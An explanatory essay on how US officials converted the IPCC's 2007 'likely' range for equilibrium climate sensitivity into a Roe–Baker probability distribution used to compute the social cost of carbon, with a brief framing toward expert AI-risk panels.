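# From IPCC climate-sensitivity ranges to the US social cost of carbon, and what this implies for an AI risk panel

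## Why did the US government need a probability distribution for climate sensitivity?

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage caused by emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. It adds up the harm (lower farm output, flooded property, illness, degraded ecosystems) over all the years in which the gas affects the climate and converts the total to a present value. US federal agencies began using such estimates in 2008 to weigh the benefits of regulations that cut emissions against their costs. If the SCC is $20 and a new standard for refrigerators prevents a million tons of emissions, the agency counts $20 million among the benefits.

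The size of the damage depends heavily on how much the planet warms, which nobody knows exactly. In 2010 a group of US officials fitted a probability distribution to a statement about warming from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. They ran the distribution through three economic models to get the dollar values that agencies then used in their analyses. A government that wanted to do the same with an expert panel's judgment on AI risk would face many of the same choices.

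### The basic terms

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the long-run rise in global average surface temperature after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. If ECS is 3 °C, a world that settled at about 550 parts per million, roughly twice the preindustrial concentration, would eventually be 3 °C warmer. "Long-run" here means a century or two. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) left out slower effects, such as large changes in ice sheets, that take many hundreds to thousands of years.

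An integrated assessment model combines the climate and the economy in one set of equations. It converts emissions into atmospheric concentrations, concentrations into temperature, and temperature into economic loss. To get an SCC, an analyst runs the model once as a baseline and again with some extra carbon dioxide in one year, then takes the difference in damages. The US group used three such models: DICE (by the economist William Nordhaus), FUND (by Richard Tol) and PAGE (by Chris Hope). ECS is a key input to all three.

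The discount rate is the yearly rate at which an analyst reduces future damages to a present value. $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5.20 today at a rate of 3 percent a year, and 76 cents at 5 percent.

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every range of values a quantity might take. For example, a forecaster might give a 20 percent chance of less than 5 millimeters of rain, a 50 percent chance of 5 to 10, and a 30 percent chance of more than 10. The median is the value with half the probability on either side, and the mean is the ordinary average. If nine people earn $30,000 and a tenth person earns $330,000, the median income is $30,000 but the mean is $60,000, because the one large income raises the mean. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of the distribution lies, so a baby at the 95th percentile for weight is heavier than 95 percent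 of babies.

The IPCC does not normally publish its conclusions as curves. It attaches words from a fixed likelihood scale to statements. The scale has other terms, but the panel's 2007 judgment on climate sensitivity used these two, which the working group read as follows:

| IPCC term | Probability that the statement is true | Probability left over |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | more than 66 percent | less than 34 percent |
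| Very likely | more than 90 percent | less than 10 percent |

Both figures are minimums. When the panel said in 2007 that ECS was "likely" between 2 and 4.5 °C, readers could not tell whether its scientists had a probability of 67 percent or 85 percent in mind, or how they would divide the remaining probability between values below and above that range.

### Who wanted a number

The demand for dollar figures long predates federal climate regulation. In *Executive Order 12866*, President Bill Clinton (1993) told agencies to assess the costs and benefits of proposed rules, and to adopt a rule only after "a reasoned determination" that its benefits justified its costs. Where statutes allowed, agencies were to choose the approach with the largest net benefits. The order assigned the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to review the more important rules, including those with an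 annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, but exempted independent regulatory agencies from that review.

The order did not force anyone to price carbon. Clinton asked for numbers only as far as agencies could usefully estimate them, and allowed for a description in words where a benefit was hard to quantify. For fifteen years agencies made full use of that room. According to Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton (2011), in *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Use in U.S. Federal Rulemakings*, no federal cost-benefit analysis before 2008 put a value on reductions in carbon dioxide. (All three economists took part in the later working group, so theirs is an insiders' account.)

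A lawsuit over pickup trucks and SUVs changed this. In April 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set fuel economy standards for light trucks of model years 2008 to 2011. For model year 2011, it added fuel-saving technology to each manufacturer's fleet, on paper, until the next improvement would cost as much as it was worth. With this method, leaving out any benefit lowers the standard. NHTSA left out the benefit of reducing carbon dioxide emissions, arguing that published estimates varied too widely and the value was too uncertain to include. Eleven states, the District of Columbia, New York City and four public interest groups challenged the rule in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

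They won on this point. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA*, Judge Betty Fletcher (2007) wrote for the court that the value of cutting emissions fell within a range but was "certainly not zero." NHTSA's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the range began at $3 per ton of carbon. The lawyer also argued that the agency had assigned no value rather than a value of zero, but the judges saw no difference.

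The rest of Fletcher's reasoning addressed NHTSA's claim of uncertainty. NHTSA had never explained why it thought the range was so wide, even though several commenters and a National Academy of Sciences committee had all recommended $50 per ton of carbon. (That is $13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide, since a ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of the gas. People often confused the two units in the early debate, as NHTSA did in the rule.) The agency had also put dollar values on other uncertain effects, including crashes, noise, congestion and energy security. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had calculated that using the $50 figure could raise the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon, while the rule raised the standard by only 1.5 miles per gallon over its whole term. The court found NHTSA's decision arbitrary and capricious, the usual legal test for unreasoned agency action,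 and sent the rule back with an instruction to include a dollar value.

On 18 August 2008 the Ninth Circuit replaced its first opinion with *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), which is now the opinion of record and keeps the passage on carbon. The summary in the Climate Litigation Database's *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* mentions one change, to the relief the judges granted on environmental review.

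The Ninth Circuit decided one case under the fuel economy statute, not Clinton's order. It held that the statute neither requires nor forbids setting standards by cost-benefit analysis, but that an agency that chooses this method cannot "put a thumb on the scale" by leaving out a major benefit. Later accounts sometimes describe the ruling more broadly. The National Academies' *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016), for example, presents it as a requirement to count carbon benefits in every regulatory impact analysis. Still, other agencies had reason to expect the same treatment if they cited uncertainty and assigned no value to carbon benefits.

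So they entered something, and the somethings did not match. The working group later collected the values:

| Agency action | Dollars per ton of carbon dioxide | Damages counted |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation, 2008 proposal | 7 (range 0 to 14) | United States only |
| Department of Energy, October 2008 rule | 0 to 20 | United States only |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2008 advance notice | 40 at a discount rate of about 3 percent, 68 at about 2 percent | World |
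| Department of Transportation, final fuel economy rule for model year 2011 | 2 | United States only |
| Same rule | 33, with 80 as a sensitivity test | World |

These figures are in 2006 or 2007 dollars, and the first row applies to emissions in 2011 while the others apply to 2007, so the comparison is a little rough, but these differences are small relative to the gap between the estimates. A regulation that prevented 10 million tons of emissions would be credited with $20 million in benefits at the lowest nonzero figure and $680 million at the Environmental Protection Agency's higher one. Much of that gap comes from a choice about whose losses to count, and some from the discount rate, neither of which is a question about the climate.

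### The working group and its stopgap values

In 2009 the new Obama administration set out to give every agency the same estimates of the social cost of carbon. The Council of Economic Advisers and OMB convened what became the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon. Six of its twelve members were White House offices: the two conveners, the Council on Environmental Quality, the National Economic Council, the Office of Energy and Climate Change, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The other six were the Environmental Protection Agency and the Departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy, Transportation and the Treasury. The IPCC was not a member. The group was part of the executive branch, and several of its members wrote the rules that would use its estimates.

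The group began with interim figures, which it produced by averaging published SCC estimates from recent versions of DICE, FUND and PAGE rather than doing original analysis. The averages were $33 per ton at a discount rate of about 3 percent and $5 at about 5 percent, and the central value, $19, is the midpoint of those two. All three figures are in 2006 dollars and cover worldwide damages from emissions in 2007. According to the National Academies, the Department of Energy was the first to use the interim figures, in an August 2009 efficiency standard for beverage vending machines.

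The working group produced two more interim values, $55 and $10, by treating the future path of the discount rate as uncertain. It kept the same published estimates and starting discount rates, so this change alone raised $33 to $55 and $5 to $10. A simple calculation shows how uncertainty can have such a large effect. If the discount rate is certain to be 3 percent, $100 of damage in a century is worth $5.20 now. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent, the present value is either $36.97 or 76 cents, which averages $18.87. The average present value is more than three times as high, even though the average rate is still 3 percent.

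### Why a range was not enough

Climate sensitivity behaves similarly. In DICE, damage rises with the square of warming, so 4 °C does four times the harm of 2 °C. Suppose ECS can take only three values, 2, 3 or 7 °C, carbon dioxide doubles and stays at that level, and damage, in arbitrary units, equals the square of the warming. The table shows the calculation for two sets of odds.

| | Damage | Equal odds | Long odds on 7 °C |
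|---|---|---|---|
| ECS of 2 °C | 4 | 1 in 3 | 45 percent |
| ECS of 3 °C | 9 | 1 in 3 | 45 percent |
| ECS of 7 °C | 49 | 1 in 3 | 10 percent |
| Average ECS | | 4.0 °C | 2.95 °C |
| Damage at the average ECS | | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| Average damage | | 20.7 | 10.75 |

In both columns, the average damage exceeds the damage at the average temperature, by 29 percent with equal odds and by 24 percent with long odds. An analyst who ran the model once, at a single best estimate of ECS, would therefore underestimate the average damage. The size of the error depends on the upper tail, the part of the distribution that covers unusually high values. In the last column, the 7 °C outcome has a one in ten chance of occurring but accounts for almost half of the average damage.

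The table also shows why a range alone isn't enough to calculate average damage. Both columns fit "between 2 and 7 °C," but the average damage in one is nearly double that in the other. The analyst needs the probabilities of different values within the range and, if the true value might fall outside it, as with the IPCC's "likely" range, the probabilities of values beyond it too.

The SCC measures the damage from a single extra ton, which, like total damage, grows with the square of ECS, at least if one ignores the delay before the planet reaches its long-run temperature. This is because a higher ECS has two effects that multiply together. The extra ton adds more warming, and each further tenth of a degree does more damage because the world is already hotter.

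The objection is stronger when applied to the shape of the damage curve. If damage rose in a straight line with temperature, the government would need only the mean ECS. The three models disagree on the shape. PAGE treats the exponent as uncertain, from 1 (a straight line) to 3, and in FUND, under default settings, the first 3 °C or so of warming is a net benefit to the world economy. How much the distribution matters therefore depends on economic assumptions that the working group mostly left to the modelers.

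The version of DICE that the group received used a fixed number for each parameter, including ECS. The group decided to use the same ECS distribution in all three models. Its members were aware that treating climate sensitivity probabilistically preserves the effect of nonlinear damages on the result, as Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton explain in *Developing a Social Cost of Carbon for US Regulatory Analysis* (2013).

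In a memo on Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, OMB had also asked for formal probability analysis of any rule with an impact of more than a billion dollars, and had warned that it might send back rules whose analysis fell short. The working group wanted a figure for worse-than-expected outcomes alongside its averages, and in 2010 it chose the 95th percentile of the SCC, which can only be calculated from a probability distribution. The IPCC had supplied a range, a central value and two terms from its likelihood scale, so the officials had to work out the rest of the distribution themselves.

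## What did the IPCC say about climate sensitivity in 2007, and what did it leave open?

When the working group met in 2009, the IPCC's latest full assessment was its fourth, from 2007. The panel's conclusion about ECS takes up three sentences of that assessment, at the end of a summary of the evidence titled Box 10.2. In them the IPCC (2007) made four claims:

- ECS is "likely" between 2 and 4.5 °C.
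- Its "most likely value" is about 3 °C.
- It is "very likely" larger than 1.5 °C.
- Values well above 4.5 °C "still cannot be excluded," although they generally fit the evidence less well than values inside the range.

The panel's likelihood scale includes "likely" and "very likely" but not "most likely" or "cannot be excluded," which are ordinary English.

The 2007 assessment was the first in which the IPCC attached a probability to the range. A 1979 National Research Council report had given a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and the IPCC repeated it in each of its first three assessments. The third, in 2001, called the range "likely." But in a footnote to Box 10.2 of the 2007 report, the panel explained that it had earlier used the word only in a general sense, not as a calibrated judgment. The 2001 chapter that assessed the range had cited no probabilistic studies.

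### The evidence in Box 10.2

Nobody can measure ECS directly, because that would mean doubling carbon dioxide, holding it at that level and waiting a century or two. The panel relied on indirect evidence from how the climate responded to past changes and how climate models behave.

Most of the studies of past climate used temperature records from the last 150 years or so. As the IPCC describes the method, researchers run a fairly simple climate model hundreds or thousands of times. Each run uses a different combination of values for ECS, the rate at which the ocean takes up heat and, in some studies, the cooling effect of aerosols (fine particles that reflect sunlight, many of them from burning fuel). The researchers then compare each run with the measured warming and give more weight to the combinations that reproduce it. They add up the weights for each value of ECS to get a probability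 distribution.

The table combines the results of these studies, as the IPCC summarized them, with the other evidence in Box 10.2.

| Evidence | Result for ECS | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature records, mostly of the past 150 years | Usually most likely between 2 and 3 °C; 95th percentile anywhere from 5 to 10 °C or more | Uncertain aerosol cooling and ocean heat uptake |
| Cooling after large volcanic eruptions | Best match around 3 °C, reasonable match from 1.5 to 4.5 °C | Does not exclude values above 4.5 °C |
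| The last ice age | Broadly supports the other estimates | Two studies with substantially different results |
| One climate model with many different settings, compared with today's climate | Most likely around 3.2 °C, very unlikely below about 2 °C | Upper end depends on how researchers choose the settings |
| 18 leading climate models | 5th to 95th percentile of 2.1 to 4.4 °C, mean of 3.3 °C | The models are not a systematic sample of the uncertainty |

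The evidence agrees fairly well on the lower end of the range. Most of the studies of past climate put the 5th percentile between 1 and 2.2 °C, so the panel could call values above 1.5 °C "very likely." It also gained confidence because several largely independent methods gave similar central values.

The model results deserve less weight than their narrow spread suggests. Knutti and Hegerl (2008), in *The equilibrium sensitivity of the Earth's temperature to radiation changes*, noted that all three studies that varied a model's settings used versions of the same model, so they may share its errors. The 18 leading models are what the panel called an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning the ones that research groups happened to have built. Their range had barely moved in decades, which Knutti and Hegerl said could indicate either disturbingly little progress or robust results.

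### Why high values are hard to rule out

Much of the difficulty comes from aerosols. Greenhouse gases add energy to the climate system, and aerosols offset part of it. The net effect of all such influences is called the forcing, and scientists express it in watts per square meter. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7. Part of the forcing goes into heating the ocean, and the extra heat that a warmer surface sends to space balances the rest. That gives a simple estimate:

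ECS = 3.7 × warming so far ÷ (forcing − ocean heat uptake)

Suppose the planet has warmed by 0.8 °C and the ocean is taking up 0.9 watts per square meter (round figures, for illustration). A forcing of 2.5 watts per square meter then implies an ECS of 1.9 °C, while 2.0 implies 2.7 °C, 1.5 implies 4.9 °C, and 1.2 implies 9.9 °C. The closer the forcing is to the ocean's uptake, the more a small error in either one changes the estimate. In 2007 scientists could not rule out that aerosols had canceled most of the 20th century's greenhouse forcing, which would leave a small net forcing and imply a high ECS.

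Knutti and Hegerl illustrated the problem with two simulations. One had an ECS of 2 °C and a forcing of 2.5 watts per square meter in 2000. The other had an ECS of 6 °C and a forcing of 1.4. Both matched the observed warming about equally well, but they diverged widely over the 21st century.

The ocean also delays warming, and the delay is longer when ECS is high. Shorter-term warming is usually measured by the transient climate response (TCR), which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 percent a year. That doubling takes about 70 years. In a simple model the National Academies used as an example, an ECS of 3 °C goes with a TCR of 2 °C, and doubling ECS to 6 °C raises TCR by only 40 percent, to 2.8 °C. Decades of warming therefore give limited information about ECS. Volcanic eruptions give even less, because their effect fades before most of the difference between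 high and low ECS can appear.

The long upper tail for ECS has another cause, which better measurements of past warming would not remove. Warming causes changes, such as more water vapor in the air and less snow and ice on the ground, that cause further warming. The feedback factor, f, is the net strength of these processes, and ECS equals 1.2 °C divided by (1 − f). If f is 0.6, ECS is 3 °C. Lowering f by 0.2 reduces ECS by 1 °C, to 2 °C, but raising f by 0.2 increases ECS by 3 °C, to 6 °C. Even symmetrical uncertainty about f therefore produces a long upper tail for ECS. In an example by Knutti and Hegerl, bringing the 95th percentile of ECS down from about 8.5 to 6 °C would require cutting the uncertainty about f by about 30 percent.

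When data are this weak, a researcher's starting assumptions affect the result. The studies of observed warming begin with a prior, a distribution for what the researcher considers plausible before looking at the data. Many used a uniform prior, which treats all values of ECS between two limits as equally probable. If the limits are 0 and 10 °C, 55 percent of the probability lies above 4.5 °C before any data are used. Other researchers treated all feedback strengths as equally probable, which gives less probability to high values of ECS. Knutti and Hegerl concluded that no prior is neutral.

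### What the statement leaves open

In 2010 Robert Socolow, a Princeton engineer, was drafting part of a National Research Council report and wanted to tell lay readers the probability that ECS was above 4.5 °C. He subtracted 66 percent from 100 percent, divided by two and got 17 percent, or about one chance in six. *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements* (Socolow, 2011) recounts that this figure appears nowhere in the IPCC's assessment. Socolow had assumed that "likely" meant exactly 66 percent and that the remaining probability was split equally above and below the range, neither of which the IPCC had said.

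**"Likely" sets a minimum probability.** The IPCC (2005) also told the assessment's lead authors, in its guidance notes, to treat the boundaries between categories as "fuzzy." Other experts read "likely" the way Socolow did. *Call Off the Quest* (2007), an article in *Science*, puts the chance that ECS lies outside the range at "1-in-3," but one in three is roughly the most that the word allows.

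**The IPCC did not specify how the remaining probability splits between low and high values.** Suppose the chance that ECS is between 2 and 4.5 °C is 67 percent. The other 33 percent could be 5 percent below the range and 28 percent above it, or 28 percent below and 5 percent above, as long as less than 10 percent falls below 1.5 °C. Both splits fit the IPCC's wording, but the first makes an ECS above 4.5 °C more than five times as likely as the second.

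The authors had tried to settle this. Martin Manning, one of the leaders of the IPCC's physical science group, told Socolow that they agreed on some things but not on a complete probability distribution. Some thought an ECS above 4.5 °C was "very unlikely," which on the IPCC's scale means a probability of less than 10 percent. Others argued that the upper end was too hard to pin down. Manning drew a graph to help them reconcile the percentages, labeling the area above the range both "17%" and "Cannot be excluded." The IPCC published only the second label. Socolow suspected that the phrase was a compromise with authors who would otherwise have wanted a lopsided range, with a 17 percent probability below it and 5 percent above.

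**The IPCC did not quantify the upper tail.** Its Technical Summary said that some studies did not rule out an ECS of 6 °C or more, but that the evidence was too weak to specify a 95th percentile or a "very likely" range. That is a serious gap for anyone calculating average damage. The panel cut off the curves in Box 10.2 at 10 °C to make them comparable, and did not claim that 10 °C was a physical limit.

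**"Most likely" could mean three things.** In Box 10.2, the panel used "most likely values" to mean the modes, or peaks, of the distributions in individual studies. But it did not define "most likely" in its own conclusion, and in the Technical Summary it wrote "best estimate" instead. The US working group observed that in common usage "most likely" could refer to the mode, the median or the mean, and chose the median. In a distribution with a long upper tail, the mode is usually the lowest of the three and the mean the highest, so more than half of the probability would lie above 3 °C if that is the mode, and less than half if it is the mean.

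The IPCC's rules allowed it to publish a full probability distribution. Its 2005 guidance listed ways of describing uncertainty, from the direction of change alone to a full distribution, and authors were to go as far down the list as they thought appropriate. For ECS they stopped one step before the end. The panel explained in Box 10.2 that there was "no well-established formal way" to derive a single distribution from studies with different assumptions. It also noted that most of the studies ignored possible errors in the structure of their models and so probably understated the uncertainty, but that several methods together should narrow the range more than any one of them.

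In 2006, Annan and Hargreaves combined evidence from 20th-century warming, volcanic eruptions and the last ice age, and put the chance of an ECS above 4.5 °C at less than 5 percent. The panel reported this result cautiously, because such a calculation overstates certainty if it treats related lines of evidence as independent.

### An allowance for unknown errors

The IPCC may also have adjusted its probabilities before publishing them. The National Academies noted in Box 3-2 of their 2016 report that, for quantities scientists can observe only indirectly, the IPCC typically states likelihoods one level lower than the formal evidence suggests. This allows for unknown structural errors, such as a process that every model omits or gets wrong. If the calculations give a range a 90 percent probability, the IPCC might call it "likely" instead of "very likely." One reason for doing so, according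 to the 2005 guidance, is that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty.

The Academies made the remark in passing, in a discussion of TCR in the IPCC's 2013 report. But the IPCC had made a similar adjustment to TCR in 2007, and explained it. The climate models gave a 5th to 95th percentile range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C, which covers 90 percent of the distribution. Citing structural uncertainty and possible errors in how the models treat the ocean, the IPCC widened the range to 1 to 3 °C and gave it a probability of only 80 percent.

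The ECS figures look similar. The models' 5th to 95th percentile range was 2.1 to 4.4 °C, and the panel called 2 to 4.5 °C "likely." But it is hard to know how much of this was a deliberate allowance, because most of the observational studies had 95th percentiles well above 4.5 °C. An author who trusted those studies more than the models could have arrived at "likely" without any adjustment.

The size of the adjustment matters to anyone who turns the statement into a distribution. If the remaining probability is split evenly, a 90 percent range leaves 5 percent on each side, while a two-thirds range leaves almost 17 percent. An analyst who reads "likely" as exactly two-thirds therefore adopts whatever allowance the panel had already made for unknown errors. If the analyst then widens the distribution to allow for flaws in the models, some of the same doubt is counted twice. The analyst can't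 practically remove the panel's allowance, because the IPCC never said how large it was.

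## How did the working group turn the statement into a distribution?

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon turned the IPCC's four worded claims into one distribution in about three pages of its 2010 document. It rewrote the claims as numerical conditions, fitted four types of distribution to them, and chose one.

Before fitting any distributions, the group consulted "several lead authors" of the IPCC chapter that contains Box 10.2. Its account doesn't name these scientists or report their advice. Greenstone and colleagues, who took part in the process, repeat the account's sentence about the consultation without adding to it. The lead authors may have approved every choice described below, or they may only have explained what they had written. They can't have given the group an agreed distribution, because the IPCC's authors had not agreed on one in 2007.

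### The three constraints

The group calibrated each distribution by choosing parameters that met three conditions. It used the same conditions for every distribution and attributed all three to the IPCC.

| Constraint | What the IPCC had published | What the group added |
|---|---|---|
| The median is 3 °C | A "most likely value" of about 3 °C | "Most likely" means the median |
| The probability of 2 to 4.5 °C is two-thirds | ECS is "likely" in this range | "Likely" means exactly two-thirds |
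| The probability of values below 0 °C or above 10 °C is zero | Graphs that cover 0 to 10 °C | Values above 10 °C are impossible |

The group gave the IPCC's definition of "likely" in a footnote, so it knew that the term sets a minimum probability. But fitting a curve requires a single probability, and analysts usually use the lowest one the term allows. The National Academies later described the group as following the standard interpretation of the IPCC's terms.

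The 10 °C limit has the weakest connection to the IPCC's conclusions. The group cited the IPCC's chapter on observed climate change, which had scaled the published curves to the span from 0 to 10 °C for comparison. Many of the studies had already used similar limits, because researchers had to choose a range of ECS values to simulate. The IPCC explained that computer time restricted this range, although it generally covered what experts considered possible. The 10 °C limit therefore reflects some expert judgment, but about how high a value to simulate.

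The lower limit of 0 °C made no difference, because none of the fitted curves gives any probability to negative values.

The list omits two of the IPCC's claims. The group did not require a probability of at least 90 percent for values above 1.5 °C, and it had no number for the remark that values well above 4.5 °C "still cannot be excluded." It returned to both claims once it had the fitted curves.

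### Four candidate curves

Three of the candidates are standard statistical distributions. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows the normal, bell-shaped curve, and economists often use it for incomes. The gamma distribution is common in work on rainfall, and engineers use the Weibull distribution for the lifetimes of machine parts. The fourth, the Roe–Baker distribution, comes from climate science and is the distribution of ECS that results if the feedback factor, f, follows a normal curve.

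These are the main results that the working group published for the four fitted curves:

| | Roe–Baker | Log-normal | Gamma | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1.5 °C | 1.3% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 10.2% |
| Probability of 2 to 4.5 °C | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 5th percentile (°C) | 1.72 | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Mode (°C) | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.65 | 2.90 |
| Median (°C) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
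| Mean (°C) | 3.50 | 3.28 | 3.19 | 3.07 |
| 90th percentile (°C) | 5.86 | 5.14 | 4.93 | 4.69 |
| 95th percentile (°C) | 7.14 | 5.97 | 5.59 | 5.17 |

The curves agree on the median and the two-thirds range because the group made them agree, and they differ on nearly everything else. The 95th percentile runs from 5.2 to 7.1 °C. At the other end, the Weibull curve has slightly more than 10 percent of its probability below 1.5 °C, so it just misses the IPCC's "very likely" claim despite meeting all three constraints. (The IPCC told its authors to treat such boundaries as fuzzy, so a miss of 0.2 percentage points means little.)

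The group defended its use of the median in a footnote. It conceded that "most likely" strictly means the mode, but it tried setting the mean, the median and the mode of the Roe–Baker curve to 3 °C, which gave 95th percentiles of 5.6, 7.1 and 8.6 °C respectively. The group observed that 5.6 and 8.6 °C were at the lower and upper ends of the range in the literature, and preferred the result in between. It also examined the curves that the IPCC had cut off at 10 °C. Their medians averaged 3.1 °C and their modes only 2.3 °C, so "about 3 °C" describes a typical median much better than a typical mode.

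The comparison of medians and modes is the better argument, because the other relies on how each meaning of the phrase would affect the upper tail, which is a separate question from what the phrase means. But the comparison isn't conclusive. The IPCC had also relied on climate models, whose results centered on 3.2 or 3.3 °C, so an author who meant the mode could have arrived at 3 °C too.

### Why a symmetric feedback factor gives a long upper tail

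The Roe–Baker curve takes its name from Roe and Baker (2007), *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, a four-page article in *Science* by two earth scientists at the University of Washington. They wanted to explain why three decades of research had barely narrowed the range for ECS, not to supply governments with a distribution.

They start from the formula ECS = 1.2 / (1 − f). The 1.2 °C is the warming that doubled carbon dioxide would cause without any feedbacks. If f is 0.6, feedbacks add another 0.72 °C (60 percent of 1.2) to the first 1.2 °C, which leads to another 0.43 °C, and so on. The total approaches 3 °C, which is 1.2 / (1 − 0.6).

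The feedback factor f is a sum of separate feedbacks. In 2006, Soden and Held analyzed a set of climate models that Roe and Baker later used. In those models, water vapor and related changes in the atmosphere's temperature profile contributed 0.31 on average, clouds 0.22, and the loss of reflective snow and ice 0.09, for a total of 0.62. The cloud feedback varied most across models, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.12, compared with 0.04 for water vapor and 0.02 for snow and ice. Treating the three as independent gives a standard deviation of about 0.13 for f as a whole.

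Now suppose that f follows a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Getting from there to a distribution for ECS takes three steps:

1. ECS has the value S exactly when f = 1 − 1.2/S.
2. A small change in S corresponds to a change in f that is 1.2/S² times as large.
3. The probability density of ECS at S is therefore the normal density of f at 1 − 1.2/S, multiplied by 1.2/S².

Written out in full, the Roe–Baker density is:

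h(S) = 1.2 / (s √(2π) S²) × exp( −½ [ (1 − m − 1.2/S) / s ]² )

The long tail comes from the second step. As ECS increases from 2 to 3 °C, f rises from 0.40 to 0.60, but from 6 to 7 °C it rises only from 0.80 to 0.83. High values of ECS correspond to a narrow band of f just below 1, so whatever probability f has in that band is spread over many degrees of warming.

Much of this was already known. *The certainty of uncertainty* (2007), a post on RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, cited papers from 1984 and 1988 with essentially the same result. It called the new article the clearest treatment so far, but added that the formula does not by itself make extreme warming more probable than scientists had thought. Evidence about past climates could still count against very high values.

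Roe and Baker assumed a normal distribution for f as a convenience. They called the assumption "commonplace" and noted that the general features of their results do not depend on it. The National Academies similarly noted that many other symmetric distributions for f would produce a long upper tail. But the far end of the tail does depend on which distribution is used. If f were equally likely to have any value between 0.4 and 0.8, for example, the median of ECS would still be 3 °C and the distribution would still stretch further above the median than below it, but it would stop at 6 °C.

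A normal curve has no upper limit, which creates two problems. First, it gives some probability to values of f at or above 1, where each round of warming triggers another at least as large and the total never settles. Roe and Baker described such values as unphysical. Second, as f approaches 1 from below, ECS becomes very large, and its density falls only in proportion to 1/S², which is so slow that the mean is infinite. The range from 1,000 to 10,000 °C adds about as much to the mean as the range from 100 to 1,000 °C. An analyst who wants an average therefore has to cut off the Roe–Baker curve somewhere.

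### Working the calibration

The working group did not print the mean and standard deviation of f beside its results, but anyone can recover these two unknowns from the two conditions set by the median and the two-thirds range. The following calculation reconstructs them this way and is not the group's own.

It begins by converting each temperature into a value of f. The 10 °C limit becomes f = 0.88, the median becomes 0.60, and the ends of the "likely" range become 0.40 and 0.73. The task is then to find a normal curve that satisfies both conditions after everything above 0.88 is gone. A mean of 0.618 and a standard deviation of 0.185 do the job:

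| ECS | f | Normal curve below this point | After cutting at 0.88 and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 0.20 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 2 °C | 0.40 | 11.9% | 12.9% |
| 3 °C | 0.60 | 46.1% | 50.0% |
| 4.5 °C | 0.73 | 73.3% | 79.6% |
| 6 °C | 0.80 | 83.7% | 90.9% |
| 10 °C | 0.88 | 92.2% | 100% |

The last column is the third divided by 92.2 percent, the share of the curve that remains after the cut. Half of the probability now lies below 3 °C, and 66.7 percent (79.6 minus 12.9) lies between 2 and 4.5 °C, as required. The curve's 5th percentile (1.73 °C), mean (3.49 °C) and 95th percentile (7.11 °C) are all within 0.03 °C of the figures that the group published.

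In this curve, the mean of f corresponds to an ECS of 3.1 °C, one standard deviation below the mean to 2.1 °C, and one standard deviation above it to 6.1 °C.

The cut at 10 °C discards about 8 percent of the original normal curve. Roughly 2 percentage points of that have an f of 1 or more, where the formula gives no meaningful temperature, and the other 6 correspond to an ECS above 10 °C. Among the other candidates, the cut removes about 0.2 percent of the log-normal curve and practically nothing from the gamma and Weibull curves. The constraint with the least support in the IPCC's assessment therefore mainly affected the curve the group later chose. If the group had cut the same normal curve for f at 20 °C, the mean ECS would have been about 3.9 °C instead of 3.5 °C, while the median would have risen by less than 0.1 °C.

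The reconstruction also shows which parts of the distribution came from climate science and which came from interpreting the IPCC's wording. The mean of f, 0.618, is almost identical to the 0.62 from the models that Soden and Held analyzed, but the group's standard deviation of 0.185 is larger than the 0.13 from those models or the 0.14 from a second set that Roe and Baker used. The group got its wider spread by treating "likely" as a probability of exactly two-thirds. With a mean of 0.62, a standard deviation of 0.13 and the same cut at 10 °C, the probability of an ECS between 2 and 4.5 °C would be 78 percent.

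The wider spread could still be right, because the climate models are not a systematic sample and may share errors. When Roe and Baker fitted their formula to a range of published distributions for ECS, they needed standard deviations from 0.10 to 0.35. The value of 0.185 is well inside that range, but feedback theory did not determine it.

### Why the group chose Roe–Baker

The working group gave two reasons for its choice. One was that Roe–Baker was the only candidate based on a theoretical understanding of how the climate responds to greenhouse gases. It described the other three as arbitrary choices, made for "simplicity, convenience, and general shape." It also listed what the theory assumes:

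- Without feedbacks, ECS would be 1.2 °C.
- The feedbacks are proportional to the change in temperature.
- The uncertainty about them is normally distributed.

On the 1.2 °C there was widespread agreement, according to the group, and the other two were common assumptions.

The physical relation between f and ECS is a good reason to prefer a curve that leans toward high values, and it provides a basis for the curve's shape that a log-normal curve lacks. It is a weaker reason to trust the exact probabilities at 7 or 9 °C. Roe and Baker acknowledged that the extreme end of their distribution results from choosing a normal curve for f, which they did because it simplified the analysis.

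The group also chose Roe–Baker for its upper tail. The IPCC had not ruled out high values but gave no number for them, so the group looked for numbers in the underlying research. In the 21 studies reviewed by Newbold and Daigneault (2009), the 95th percentiles had a mean and median of 7.2 °C. For the nine truncated distributions in the IPCC's report, the mean 95th percentile was 7.5 °C and the median was 7.9 °C. Roe–Baker's 95th percentile of 7.1 °C is close to all of these, while the other candidates' are between 5.2 and 6.0 °C.

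The match is real, but only with individual studies, most of which rest on one kind of evidence. The IPCC expected several methods together to narrow the range, which is a reason for a shorter tail than the average study has. It also warned about structural errors, which are a reason for a longer one. It did not say which effect was larger.

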